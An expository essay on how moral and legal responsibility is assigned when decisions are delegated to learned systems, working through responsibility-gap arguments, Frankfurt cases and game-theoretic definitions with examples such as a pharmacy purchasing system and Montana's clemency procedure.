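# Locating responsibility in delegated decisions carried out by learned systems

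## The parts of a delegated decision

A delegated decision is one that a person or organisation, the principal, leaves to someone or something else to make on their behalf. Managers delegate to staff and shareholders to directors, and moral philosophy and law have long had ways of deciding who is responsible for the result. Since the early 2000s, philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have asked whether these still work when the delegate is a learned system, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. They worry that such a system can cause harm for which no person meets the usual conditions of responsibility, and that the system itself may not be something anyone can sensibly blame.

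Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, define delegation as one entity charging another with fulfilling her goals. They call the first entity the "principal", a term from economics, where the second is the "agent". Economists usually assume that the agent has its own goals, such as doing less work, and ask how the principal can give it reasons to serve hers. The designer of a learned system supplies its goals, so the first problem is giving it the right ones. In both cases the principal has to leave the delegate some discretion, because she would gain nothing from its knowledge or speed if she prescribed its every move. That discretion also lets it do things she would never have approved. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, use the term "underspecification" for the degree to which a system can reach a goal without concrete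 directions on how to do so. In their example of a literature review, someone using a search engine types the queries and picks the papers herself, while someone using a more independent system gives it the topic and no longer chooses the papers.

### From intent to outcome

The principal begins with an intent, which is what she wants from the decision, including what she would mention only if asked. She then sets a policy, which may be an instruction, a rule, a goal or a requirement to ask before acting. The system observes something about the situation and acts. An outcome follows, which depends partly on chance.

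An invented case has all of these parts. A pharmacy manager tells a learned purchasing system to "keep the drug in stock at the lowest cost". The system can buy from a certified supplier, which has 0.1% of its batches contaminated, or from a cheaper uncertified one, which has 5% contaminated. The manager never said whether uncertified supply is acceptable. The system buys the cheaper drug, the batch is contaminated, and patients fall ill. At the start, the manager could instead have bought the drug herself, imposed a certified-only rule, or required the system to ask her first.

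Korinek and Balwit list three steps at which delegation can go wrong, and any of them could have failed at the pharmacy. First, the principal has to work out what her goal is, and the manager may never have considered how much risk a saving is worth. Second, she has to convey the goal, and the manager may have had a firm view about certification but left it out of the instruction. Third, the system has to act on the goal, and it may have had everything it needed and still placed the wrong order. The purchase record would look the same in all three cases.

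The result of a decision depends partly on chance. Even the certified supplier sometimes ships a bad batch, and most uncertified batches are clean, so we cannot judge the decision to buy a batch only by whether that batch was clean.

### Answering, blame and liability

When the patients' families ask who was responsible, they may be asking several things at once. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates them with a scheme that goes back to the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. Causal responsibility means only being a cause of what happened. Role responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a position, which for a pharmacy manager plausibly include vetting suppliers. Legal liability means that a party can be punished or made to pay compensation. The paper divides moral responsibility into two kinds. A person is answerable for an outcome (the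 paper's word is "attributability") if it came about through her own voluntary agency, so that it is reasonable to ask for her reasons. She is blameworthy if she also fell short of a moral duty or of the care that people owe one another, and so deserves resentment or a demand for an apology.

The manager could easily be answerable without being to blame. She chose to use the system and chose the wording, so the families can fairly ask her why. If she had good reason to think the system dealt only with certified suppliers, her explanation might end the matter.

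Liability is distinct from both. Criminal liability generally requires intention, recklessness or knowledge, a mental element known as *mens rea*. A negligence claim, the most common route to compensation in common-law countries, requires no such element. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a harm within the scope of that duty. Some regulatory offences also require no mental element (strict liability), and an employer can owe compensation for a wrong that an employee committed (vicarious liability). Porter and colleagues list causal responsibility as a necessary condition of liability, which is hard to reconcile with the employer's liability. *What's my role?* (2024), which builds on the same scheme, allows vicarious responsibility without any causal contribution. Somebody may therefore be liable for the contaminated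 batch even if nobody deserves blame for it.

### The conditions of moral responsibility

Porter's doctoral thesis, *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (2021), which predates the joint paper, gives four conditions for moral responsibility. On a fairly uncontroversial account, each is necessary and together they are sufficient.

The first is capacity. The party must be able to reason and to understand what it is doing, as a competent adult can and an infant cannot. A bearer of responsibility is a party that others can properly hold responsible.

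Causal contribution comes next, and Porter deliberately sets a low bar for it. A responsible party must be a cause of the outcome but need not be the main one; parents can be responsible for a small child's mischief. Porter and colleagues recommend testing whether the party's conduct was a necessary element of some set of conditions that together sufficed for the outcome. The manager's instruction meets this test because the system's training, the suppliers' prices and the bad batch were enough to produce the harm only in combination with it.

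The control condition is older and harder to pin down. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, Aristotle held that a voluntary action originates in the agent and that it is up to her whether to perform it. Later philosophers took this to mean that she could have done otherwise. Harry Frankfurt attacked that reading in 1969 with cases like this one. Someone plants a device in a man's brain that will force him to shoot if he wavers. He does not waver, and shoots for his own reasons. He could not have done otherwise, yet he still seems responsible. Philosophers persuaded by such cases require only that the action come from the agent's own deliberation and respond to her reasons. The formal literature has mostly kept the stronger requirement that the agent could have done otherwise. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*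 (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) quotes it as Frankfurt's own definition, although he stated it in order to reject it. This requirement is easy to express mathematically, as the condition that a party had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome.

The last part is knowledge. Someone who pumps water into a house without knowing that the well is poisoned is hardly responsible for the poisoning. Ignorance and loss of control excuse a person, but only if they are not the person's own fault. Ignorance does not excuse someone who could have found out but did not bother.

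Intention is not among the four. It affects how bad the conduct was and, in criminal law, sometimes whether there was a crime. Nobody at the pharmacy intended the medicine to be contaminated. The manager intended to secure a cheap and steady supply, and if she bears some blame, it will be for carelessness about risk.

Porter also borrows a distinction between exemption and excuse. A party that lacks capacity, or played no causal part, is exempt, so the question of its responsibility does not arise. A party that lacked control or knowledge is a candidate for responsibility but has an excuse. The problem is that if learned systems are exempt and everyone who built or used them has an excuse, nobody is left to hold responsible.

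### Matthias's argument

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that learning machines produce exactly this result. With an ordinary machine, he argues, the operator is responsible while it works as its manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible when it does not. The reason is control. The operating manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so she can run it according to her own decisions. Even a candle has an implicit manual, so a man who burns down his house while using one properly is to blame, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes. Sometimes no one is at fault for a loss even when the machine does not learn. A technician on Earth who steers a Mars vehicle through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking twenty minutes to arrive, is not at fault when it drops into a hole, and society absorbs the loss.

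In a variant of this case, the vehicle learns by storing images of the ground it has crossed, each with an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and it steers by them. It again falls into a hole, though the operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written, and that the vehicle gathered the data behind the turn on Mars, after she had handed over the program. Matthias gives a similar example of lifts in an office tower that adapt to the building's traffic. One day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach a minimum, but it could not have predicted or prevented this particular wait.

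The stories rest on the claim that programmers have less control over learning systems than over conventional programs. A programmer can read and correct every line of a conventional program. A neural network stores what it has learned in numerical weights, with no list of facts or rules that anyone could inspect, so its makers can only test it and watch how it behaves. In reinforcement learning, a system improves by trial and error. When the trials take place on the job, the designer has even less control and must permit errors as part of how the system works. Matthias describes a programmer who gradually changes from a coder into a "creator of 'software organisms'".

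Matthias argues that people are responsible only for what they can control. Control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives in light of them. In his view, nobody has enough of this control over a machine that keeps learning in use, so blaming its maker or operator for what it does would be unjust. Because he also thinks modern societies will not give up such machines, he concludes that these societies face a responsibility gap, a growing class of machine actions for which nobody can justly take responsibility. Porter recounts how Sparrow, writing about autonomous weapons in 2007, ruled out holding the programmer or the commander responsible because neither determines what the weapon will do. Sparrow also ruled out the weapon itself because it cannot suffer, which makes punishing it senseless.

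The argument depends on its claim about control, which applies to fewer cases than the stories suggest. A system that its makers train once and then leave unchanged does not learn in use, so only the point about unreadable weights applies to it. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. In another, he says that knowing 97% of lifts run close to their optimum does not usefully answer the question of responsibility, because it does not guarantee against error. But people do blame one another for ignoring statistical facts such as a contamination rate of 5%. The pharmacy manager cannot predict next Tuesday's order, but if she knew of the cheaper supplier, she could guess where an instruction to minimise cost would lead. Several replies to Matthias start from responsibility for running the risk, and others assign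 liability by rule whether or not anyone was at fault.

### Two meanings of "responsibility gap"

The phrase "responsibility gap" has since acquired a further use, as Naumov and Tao (2025) point out in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*. In the literature that followed Matthias, it means that the party who would normally answer for an outcome cannot bear responsibility, as with a small child, an animal or (on most views) a learned system. It can also mean that a group's way of deciding leaves no single member responsible, even if every member is a competent adult. Jiang and Naumov give the example of a salsa team that must send a man and a woman in the same colour to an opening ceremony. Ann, Bob and Charles forget to consult one another and arrive in red, white and blue, so the team is out of the competition. None of them could have chosen a colour that would have saved the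 team whatever the other two wore. The opposite problem is diffusion of responsibility, where several parties meet the conditions for being responsible for the same outcome. If fish die only when two factories both pollute a river, either factory alone could have saved them, and each can blame the other.

Jiang and Naumov say that the different uses of "gap" have essentially the same meaning. One can see why, since in both cases nobody left on the list of parties is responsible once everything that is not a bearer is removed. But the remedies differ. If a human buyer put in the purchasing system's place would be responsible for making the same purchase on the same instruction, the gap was there because the system is not a bearer. Himmelreich includes this substitution in his 2019 definition of a responsibility gap, which Porter quotes. The substitution would not help the salsa team, who are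 all human already. They need a different procedure, such as letting Ann dress last, after she has seen what the two men are wearing.

Whether a learned system could itself bear responsibility is disputed. Porter and colleagues argue that it could not, because such systems cannot choose not to act as they do and so are not voluntary actors. In her thesis, Porter accepts this for present systems but sees no conceptual or physical barrier to a future system that qualifies. Chan and colleagues call learned systems agents but insist that doing so does not shift any moral responsibility from humans to the system.

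Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, ask which obligations it would be useful to give an AI system, setting aside the question of what the system really is. Their model is maritime law, under which claimants can sue a ship and a court can seize and sell it, because its owner may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies. A court might similarly seize the operating funds of an AI system that has outlived its owner. This approach has long given victims something to claim against, but it addresses cases where nobody can find or reach the owner, and the pharmacy manager can be found and reached.

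## Who had the power to prevent the outcome

Whether the pharmacy manager could have prevented the uncertified purchase depends on which actions were open to her and what the system could do after each one. Computer scientists who study responsibility represent these options as a tree. At each branching point, or node, one or more parties act, and their combined actions determine which node comes next. Each path ends at a leaf, which has an outcome. In the simplest version, the outcome is either Yes or No, and every party sees all the earlier actions.

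Naumov and Tao use the launch procedure for American Minuteman II missiles as an example. The President first decides whether to order a launch. If he does, a launch requires two officers to turn their keys at the same moment. The keys are 12 feet apart, so neither officer can turn both. The decision tree has one node for the President, one for the officers, and three leaves: no order, an order without a launch, and a launch.

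### Guaranteeing an outcome

To find out who could have prevented a launch, we work backwards from the leaves. Let W(a, o) be the set of positions from which party a can guarantee outcome o, whatever the others do. Two rules build it up:

1. Every leaf with outcome o belongs to W(a, o).
2. A node belongs to W(a, o) if a has an action there after which every position that could come next already belongs to W(a, o).

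We apply the second rule until it adds nothing more, a method known as backward induction. For the outcome "no launch", each officer's set includes the two leaves without a launch, by the first rule. It also includes the officers' node, because if he does not turn his key there is no launch, whatever his colleague does. The President's node belongs too, since both positions that can follow it are already in the set. For the outcome "launch", each party's set contains only the launch leaf, because nobody can make the others cooperate.

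A party is counterfactually responsible for an outcome if, at some node on the path that led to it, that party could have guaranteed the opposite. After a launch, the President and both officers are responsible, since the President could have withheld the order and either officer could have left his key alone. If an enemy has attacked with nuclear weapons and the President decides not to retaliate, nobody is counterfactually responsible for the lack of retaliation. The President's order would not have guaranteed a launch, and the officers could not have guaranteed one either. Nobody is responsible if the President gives the order and one officer does not turn his key, because that officer could not have made his colleague turn the other one. These two of the three leaves make up the gap.

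A party's chance to prevent the outcome may have come well before the harm. Philosophers similarly take earlier choices into account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) gives the example of Tom, who turns violent when drunk. Tom could not help punching someone, but he could have declined to drink.

A person can have the power to prevent an outcome without being at fault for it. Jiang and Naumov describe an uncle who braked at a yellow light and had his neck broken when a lorry hit his car from behind. In their model, the lorry would have hit the braking car whether or not the lorry driver braked. The uncle could have prevented the collision by driving on, so he alone is counterfactually responsible for it, though few people would blame him.

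### When a procedure has no gap

Some procedures leave no gap. In another of Naumov and Tao's examples, a dean can answer Yes or No to a proposal herself, or pass it to a committee of three that votes by paper ballot. No committee member can guarantee either result, so none of them is ever responsible. The dean is always responsible, because she could have secured the opposite result at the start. Naumov and Tao remark that administrators often use committees to avoid making unpopular decisions, but by this definition doing so does not relieve them of responsibility.

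A party is a dictator at a node if she could secure either outcome from there on her own. A tree can have a dictator at one node and still lead to an outcome that no single party could have prevented. In a simplified US Senate with two senators, the Vice President breaks ties, so he is a dictator whenever the senators disagree. When they agree, he never acts, and neither senator could have guaranteed the opposite result, since changing one vote would only have passed the decision to the Vice President.

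Naumov and Tao prove that, with full information and two possible outcomes, a procedure has no gap exactly when every path from the start to a leaf contains a node with a dictator. They call such a procedure an elected dictatorship. Different paths may have different dictators.

Half of the proof is immediate. If a path contains a dictator, she could have secured the other outcome, so she is responsible for what happened.

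The other half relies on two facts. First, two parties cannot guarantee opposite outcomes from the same node, because if both used their strategies the procedure would have to end in both outcomes. Second, if a party can guarantee Yes but not No at a node, the procedure can move to a next node where this is still true. She can take an action that keeps Yes guaranteed, and she must be unable to guarantee No at some node that might follow it, because otherwise she could have guaranteed No already.

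Suppose that a procedure has no gap but that one of its paths has no dictator. Somebody is responsible at the end of that path, so somebody on it could guarantee an outcome. Suppose that, at the first node where this is so, a party can guarantee Yes. She is not a dictator, so she cannot guarantee No. By the second fact, the procedure can continue from there to a leaf with her able to guarantee Yes, but not No, at every node. The outcome at that leaf must be Yes. By the first fact, nobody else can guarantee No along the way. Whoever is responsible at that leaf must therefore have been able to guarantee No before the node we started from. This contradicts our choice of the first node at which anyone could guarantee an outcome, so every path in a procedure with no gap has a dictator.

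The argument relies on there being only two outcomes, so that preventing Yes secures No. With a third outcome, preventing one no longer settles which of the others occurs, and Naumov and Tao give a procedure without a responsibility gap in which one party can prevent any particular outcome but nobody is a dictator. Similarly, suppose a buyer crosses one of three suppliers off a list while a colleague simultaneously decides whether the order will go to the first or the last of the two that remain. The buyer can stop any given supplier from getting the order, so she is responsible whichever one gets it, but neither she nor her colleague can ensure that a given supplier gets it. The theorem still covers many complaints about delegated decisions, because these often concern a single event that either happened or did not.

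### When only humans can be responsible

Naumov and Tao allow artificial agents to be responsible. If a learned system cannot bear responsibility, a procedure avoids a responsibility gap only if some human is responsible at every leaf. Naumov and Tao do not state a theorem for this case, but we can infer from their proof that, with full information and two outcomes, some human is responsible at every leaf exactly when every path contains a node at which a human could secure either outcome. The system's moves remain in the tree and can still defeat a human's strategy.

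1. If a path contains a human dictator, she is responsible at its end, as before.
2. Suppose that every leaf has a responsible human but some path has no human dictator. Go to the first node on that path at which any human can guarantee an outcome, and say that she can guarantee Yes. She cannot guarantee No.
3. The procedure can run on from there to a Yes leaf, with her able to guarantee Yes throughout and never No. No other party, human or system, can guarantee No on the way, because she can guarantee Yes.
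4. The human who is responsible at that leaf must have been able to guarantee No before the first node at which any human could guarantee anything, which is impossible.

We can apply this to the pharmacy by taking an uncertified purchase as the outcome. We can't use contamination, because nobody can guarantee a clean batch. The manager can buy from the certified supplier herself, buy from the uncertified one, or leave the order to the system. She could guarantee either a certified or an uncertified purchase at the start, so, like the dean, she is responsible for whatever the system buys. This assumes she knows which supplier is certified.

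She could also have imposed a certified-only rule, but that would have given her the power to prevent the purchase only if the system were certain to obey. If it might misread the rule once in a thousand orders, the rule would not have given her that power. She is then responsible only because she could have bought the drug herself, even if buying every drug herself would take up her whole week.

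Now suppose that a new manager inherits the system and can neither instruct it nor stop it. Only the system acts in this tree. It could secure either outcome, so under the original theorem there is no gap and the purchasing software is responsible. Under the human-only version, there is a gap at both leaves. The analysis also depends a good deal on where we start the tree. If we started it with her predecessor's choice between installing the system and buying by hand, the predecessor would be a dictator at the first node.

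A manager with only an off switch can prevent an uncertified purchase but cannot cause one. She is therefore responsible for every uncertified purchase, and no human is responsible when no such purchase occurs. The patients' families would probably be satisfied with that. The theorem requires a dictator because it covers both outcomes. If only one outcome is harmful, it is enough that a human could have prevented that one. A missile launch is different because launching and failing to launch could both be disasters.

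Some firms might prefer to call the manager in only for difficult orders. For example, two purchasing models might each propose a supplier, with the manager deciding only when they disagree. If she has no other way to intervene, she is in the position of the US Vice President, who votes in the Senate only to break a tie. When both models choose an uncertified supplier, she never sees the order, and no human can prevent the purchase.

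### Frankfurt's objection

All of this rests on the principle that a person is responsible only if he could have done otherwise. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) set out to show that this principle is false. He begins with a man, Jones, who decides to do something for his own reasons. Someone then threatens Jones with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If Jones panics, forgets his decision and acts out of fear alone, he is not responsible for the act. But if he acts on his earlier decision, Frankfurt thinks he is fully responsible, even if he would otherwise have given in to the threat and so had no alternative.

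One might object that Jones could still have defied the threat and taken the penalty. Frankfurt responds with a case like the brain device in the previous section, in which a man called Black stands ready to force Jones's decision but never has to. Black had no effect on what Jones did, so Frankfurt sees no reason why Black's presence should excuse Jones. He proposes instead that a person is not responsible if he acted *only because* he could not have done otherwise.

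The case forms a tree with two decision nodes. Jones either acts or refuses, and if he refuses, Black either forces him or lets him go. Neither can guarantee that the act will not happen, because Black may force Jones, and Jones may act without being forced. So when Jones acts for his own reasons, nobody is counterfactually responsible. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) uses a version about a consequence, in which Jones poisons Smith, and holds that it has the same structure as the usual versions about an action.

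Montana's clemency procedure had the same tree. *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (Shi, 2023) describes the case of Barry Beach, whom a Montana court sentenced in 1984 to 100 years without parole. By 2014 his remaining hope was executive clemency, which the governor could grant only if a state board first recommended it. The board is in Jones's position and the governor is in Black's. If the board denies the petition, it is not counterfactually responsible for Beach staying in prison, because the governor might have refused anyway. The governor is not responsible either, because he never got the chance to act.

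The clemency case avoids a well-known reply to Frankfurt. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Black seems to need some sign of what Jones is about to decide. If the sign makes the decision inevitable, philosophers who think determinism rules out responsibility will deny that Jones is responsible. If it does not, Jones could still have decided otherwise. Frankfurt's supporters have built cases that try to escape this dilemma, for instance by blocking every other path in Jones's brain, but there is little consensus on whether these cases succeed. The governor needs no sign because he acts after the board has voted.

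The board could have voted the other way, but it could not have guaranteed Beach's release. A defender of the principle can therefore say that the board is responsible for its vote but not for the imprisonment. A similar reply applies to Locke's example of a man who is carried, asleep, into a room with someone he longs to see, and who stays there gladly without knowing that the door is locked. Perhaps he is responsible for deciding to stay but not for staying.

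Another defence, called the "flicker of freedom", is that Jones could at least have avoided doing the act on his own. *Self-Inflicted Frankfurt-Style Cases and Flickers of Freedom* (Robinson, 2023) defends versions of it against newer cases. In a tree, this defence relabels the leaves. If the outcome is "the board turned Beach down" instead of "Beach stayed in prison", the board could have guaranteed the opposite. Critics answer that Jones's alternative, in which he is Black's puppet, is too slight to matter. This objection seems weaker against the board, whose alternative was an ordinary recommendation.

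Relabelling has a drawback, however. Suppose the manager orders the uncertified drug at noon, and a system she cannot stop might have ordered it at one o'clock if she had not. She could have avoided placing the order, and we can hold her responsible for that. But the families want to know who is responsible for the drug reaching the patients, and under the original labels the answer is still that nobody is.

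### Seeing to it

One could naturally say that the board kept Beach in prison, since its vote settled the matter. Logicians have a rival notion for this, "seeing to it" that something happens. *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* (2023) uses it to separate active responsibility, where a party saw to an outcome it could have prevented, from passive responsibility, where the party let such an outcome happen. Shi's version requires only that the outcome was not bound to happen, even if the party itself could not have prevented it.

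Shi arrives at it by rejecting two simpler definitions. Under the first, a party sees to an outcome if it follows a plan that guarantees the outcome. A governor who privately intended to refuse clemency would then be responsible for Beach's imprisonment even if the board had already denied the petition. Shi compares this to thoughtcrime. Under the second, a party sees to an outcome by taking the step that removes the last chance of any other outcome. A doctor who leaves a patient in mortal danger for six days and gives a certain cure on the seventh would then have seen to the recovery, but she hardly deserves praise for it, because the patient could have died at any time that week.

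Shi combines the two ideas. A party is responsible for seeing to an outcome if it could guarantee the outcome from the start, kept that power throughout, and took the step that removed the last chance of anything else. Applied to the clemency procedure, the two definitions give quite different answers:

| What happens | Counterfactually responsible | Responsible for seeing to it |
|---|---|---|
| The board denies clemency and Beach stays in prison | Nobody | The board |
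| The board recommends clemency, the governor refuses, and Beach stays in prison | The governor | The governor |
| The board recommends clemency, the governor grants it, and Beach goes free | The board and the governor | Nobody |

The new definition also covers the President who declines to retaliate, and it covers Jones as long as Black might have held back. But Frankfurt says in a footnote that a programmed machine could replace Black. If the machine never fails, Jones's act was bound to happen, so under this definition he cannot be responsible for seeing to it. The same is true of the manager who orders at noon if the system was certain to order the same drug at one o'clock. Neither definition captures the judgement that she is responsible for the purchase.

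Shi proves that when there are only two parties and they take turns, somebody is always responsible in at least one of the two ways, unless the outcome was bound to happen. Some party took the step that removed the last alternative. If that party could guarantee the outcome all along, it saw to the outcome. If it could not at some node, the other party could have guaranteed the opposite there and is counterfactually responsible. When the two parties are a manager and a learned system, the responsible one may be the system.

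A third party can also reopen the gap. In December 2014 a bill came before the Montana House that would let the governor grant clemency without the board's support. Suppose the legislature rejects the bill and the board then denies the petition. The board did not see to Beach's imprisonment, because the legislature could initially have taken the decision away from it. The legislature could not have guaranteed his release, because the governor might have refused. Nobody is responsible in either sense, although Shi adds that the legislature could have prevented the gap itself. The House actually approved the bill in January 2015, and the governor granted clemency that November.

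*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (Baier, Funke and Majumdar, 2021) proposes a weaker test that does not require a guarantee. A party is responsible if it could have avoided the outcome by changing its own strategy while everyone else kept theirs. The Montana governor had publicly supported clemency, so on this test a board that denied it would be responsible for Beach's imprisonment. If the governor had been going to refuse, the board could not have changed the outcome alone, and the two would be responsible only as a group. The paper divides a group's responsibility among its members using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages how much each member adds. Here the board and the governor would each get half.

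The test depends on knowing what the others would have done. Shi objects that a governor's strategy may be impossible to observe. This is less of a problem with a learned system if its operators have kept a copy of it and its inputs, because they can rerun it to see what it would have done. Dividing responsibility helps less, because if a manager and a system share responsibility equally and the system cannot bear responsibility, nobody answers for the system's half.

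### The order of moves

If the governor in Montana decided before the board, the two would swap roles. A governor who refused would no longer be counterfactually responsible for Beach's imprisonment, because the board might have refused too. The board would be responsible if it refused after the governor had agreed, because it could have freed Beach.

Whoever acts last knows what everyone else has done, and often has a power nobody had earlier. In an example from Baier and colleagues, four bystanders come upon an accident with three victims, one after another, and each can help one victim. If the first and third help and the second walks on, the fourth can make sure nobody dies. None of the others could have guaranteed this alone.

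For this reason, having people act in turn can close a gap. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) gives a version of the polluted river example in which neither factory can be sure of saving the fish if both decide at once, but one of them can if they decide in turn. The order also affects who is responsible. In the previous section's example of the salsa dancers, there is no gap if Ann dresses last, and she alone is responsible when the colours clash. If she dresses first, followed by Bob and then Charles, there is still no gap, but both men are responsible because either could have matched her.

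Jiang and Naumov also show that having the parties act in order cannot close the clemency gap, because whichever party goes first can refuse and end the matter. It cannot remove a diffusion of responsibility that exists when everyone acts at once either, because two parties who could each prevent an outcome without seeing the other's move can still do so when they take turns.

Checking a large procedure for gaps is hard. Shi shows that when the whole tree is written out, the time needed grows in proportion to the tree's size. However, the tree can grow exponentially with the number of parties. Jiang and Naumov instead describe the procedure with a compact logical formula and fix the order of moves. They prove that deciding whether the procedure has a gap is then Π₃-complete, which computer scientists believe is harder than NP-complete.

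Whether a manager is responsible for what a learned system does can depend on which of them acts last. In one case, the manager cannot buy drugs herself. She can permit any supplier, in which case the system will certainly buy the uncertified drug, or tell it to use only certified suppliers, which it may or may not do. If she permits any supplier, she sees to the purchase in Shi's sense. But like the board, she is not counterfactually responsible for it, because the system might have ignored the stricter instruction had she given it. If the system instead had to propose each order and wait for her approval, she would act last, like the governor, and would be counterfactually responsible for every uncertified purchase she approved.

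## What each party knew when it acted

Suppose a manager has to approve each order before the system places it, but her screen shows only the drug and the quantity, not the supplier. She can press "release", which sends the order to the supplier the system proposed, or "swap supplier", which sends it to the other one. For each order, one of the buttons will prevent an uncertified purchase, but she can't tell which.

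Naumov and Tao use drawing straws to illustrate the same problem. Alice holds a long straw and a short one so that Bob cannot see which is which, and Bob pulls one. If he pulls the losing straw, he is counterfactually responsible for losing, because he could have pulled the other. Naumov and Tao reject this verdict because he could not have known which straw to pull.

### Decision points that look the same

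The tree also represents ignorance, by recording which nodes each party cannot tell apart. A party cannot tell two nodes apart if she cannot work out from what she has observed which of them she is at. She must have the same actions at both, because otherwise she could work out where she was from her options. Bob has two such nodes, one for each way that Alice can hold the straws.

A party knows how to secure an outcome if she has a plan that works wherever she might be, given what she has seen. Let K(a, o) be the set of positions from which party a knows how to secure outcome o. The simplest definition adapts the two rules of backward induction from the previous section:

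1. Every leaf with outcome o belongs to K(a, o).
2. A node belongs to K(a, o) if a has one action that leads only to positions already in K(a, o), both from that node and from every node she cannot tell apart from it.

Pulling the left straw wins at one of Bob's nodes and loses at the other, and the right straw does the reverse. He therefore has the power to win at both nodes but does not know how to win at either.

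These rules fail for people who forget. Suppose the manager is about to go on leave and could first lock the account to certified suppliers. When she returns, she will not remember whether she did. An order will be waiting, which she can approve by phone or by email. Either way, the system will buy the certified drug if the account is locked and the uncertified drug if it is not. She leaves without locking it, and the uncertified drug arrives.

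She seems clearly responsible, because she knew before she left that the lock would prevent this whatever she did later, but the two rules imply that she is not. When she returns, she cannot tell whether the account is locked, and neither phone nor email works in both cases. So under the rules, even if the account is locked, she does not count as knowing how to secure a certified purchase, and therefore she did not know how before she left either.

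Naumov and Tao, who make this point with an abstract tree, add a third rule:

3. A node belongs to K(a, o) if every action that a has there leads only to positions already in K(a, o).

Once the account is locked, the manager does not need to know what to do, because no action she can take will go wrong. Under this rule, a party is epistemically responsible for an outcome if, at some node on the path that led to it, she knew how to secure the opposite outcome. Naumov and Tao accept that the two simpler rules seem to work for parties who never forget. They add the third rule because some procedures make people set aside what they know, as when a judge tells a jury to ignore a witness.

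### Two results about gaps

With full information, a procedure has no responsibility gap exactly when every path contains someone who could secure either outcome. Naumov and Tao show that without full information, this equivalence is replaced by two separate results, each of which holds in only one direction.

A procedure has no epistemic gap if every path through it includes a node where someone knows how to secure each of the two outcomes. Whichever outcome occurs, that person knew how to secure the other.

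The second starts from a procedure without an epistemic gap. On every path, there must be a node where someone knows how to secure one outcome and has the power to secure the other, perhaps without knowing how. The proof follows the one for full information but starts from the first node where someone knows how to secure an outcome, rather than the first where someone has the power to.

The converse of the first result is false. Naumov and Tao's counterexample is a tree with three parties, which we can illustrate with a pharmacy's drug orders. The system sends some orders to a director, who can either buy the uncertified drug or permanently assign the order to the certified supplier and pass it to the manager. Other orders go straight to the manager with no supplier chosen. She cannot tell which kind she has. She can release an order unread, which buys the uncertified drug if no supplier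 has been chosen. She can also open the file and choose the supplier herself if that choice hasn't been made, or leave these decisions to a colleague.

Suppose she releases an open order and the uncertified drug arrives. She is epistemically responsible, because she knew she could ensure a certified purchase by opening the file. But she did not know how to ensure an uncertified one, since the director might already have ruled it out. Nobody on this path knew how to secure whichever of the two outcomes they chose. There is still no gap in responsibility, because in every other case the person who chose the supplier knew how to choose the other one.

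The converse of the second result fails if Bob can also give up the race. On every path, he then knows how to lose, and he has the power to win because one of the straws is the winning one. But if he pulls the wrong straw, neither he nor Alice ever knew how to make him win, so nobody is epistemically responsible for his defeat.

### Approving an order without seeing the supplier

The manager with the "release" and "swap supplier" buttons is in Bob's original position. If the uncertified drug arrives, she is counterfactually responsible but not epistemically responsible. The system is not epistemically responsible either, since it cannot predict which button she will press. The second result predicts this gap, because nobody in the procedure knows how to secure either outcome before the purchase.

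If the screen shows whether the proposed supplier is certified, the manager knows how to bring about either outcome and is epistemically responsible for whichever occurs. Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* that accountability needs at least one party with both decisive control and an informed understanding of the outcome, and that engineers should specify this when they design the system.

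The pharmacy could instead leave the screen as it is and add a "refuse" button that cancels the order. The manager would then know how to prevent an uncertified purchase, so she would be epistemically responsible for every one that went through. But she cannot see which orders are safe, so she could be sure of preventing uncertified purchases only by refusing every order, which would leave the shelves empty. The button also does not address a family's complaint that the patient never received a certified drug. One of the other two buttons would have supplied it, but she did not know which, just as Bob did not know which straw would win.

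Baier and colleagues apply a similar test to groups, whose members they treat as sharing what they know. The system had the supplier's name and the manager could approve or reject the order, so together they could have ensured a certified purchase. If a human clerk had drafted the order, we could reasonably blame the clerk and the manager for not talking to each other. If the system cannot bear responsibility, only the manager is left to blame, and she did not know who the supplier was.

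The definition does not account for partial knowledge. Suppose the manager has learned that the system proposes the uncertified supplier nineteen times out of twenty. Swapping would nearly always prevent an uncertified purchase, but it is not certain to. Under the definition, she is therefore still not epistemically responsible when she releases an order, although most people would blame her.

### The moral crumple zone

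In practice, people may blame a human operator whether or not she had the information. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such operators to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human protects an automated system by taking the blame when it fails, even though she had limited control over it.

One of Elish's cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. After a blockage had shut down the reactor, a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct reading of the water level in the steam generator tank and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission reported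 that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

A journalist later said that the plant would have recovered on its own if the operators had left the pumps alone. If he was right, they could have prevented the meltdown, but they could not tell from their instruments whether the reactor was losing water or had too much. Elish defines the crumple zone by limited control, though these operators mainly lacked information. The plant's managers had known for weeks about the trouble that led to the blockage and had chosen to keep the reactor running.

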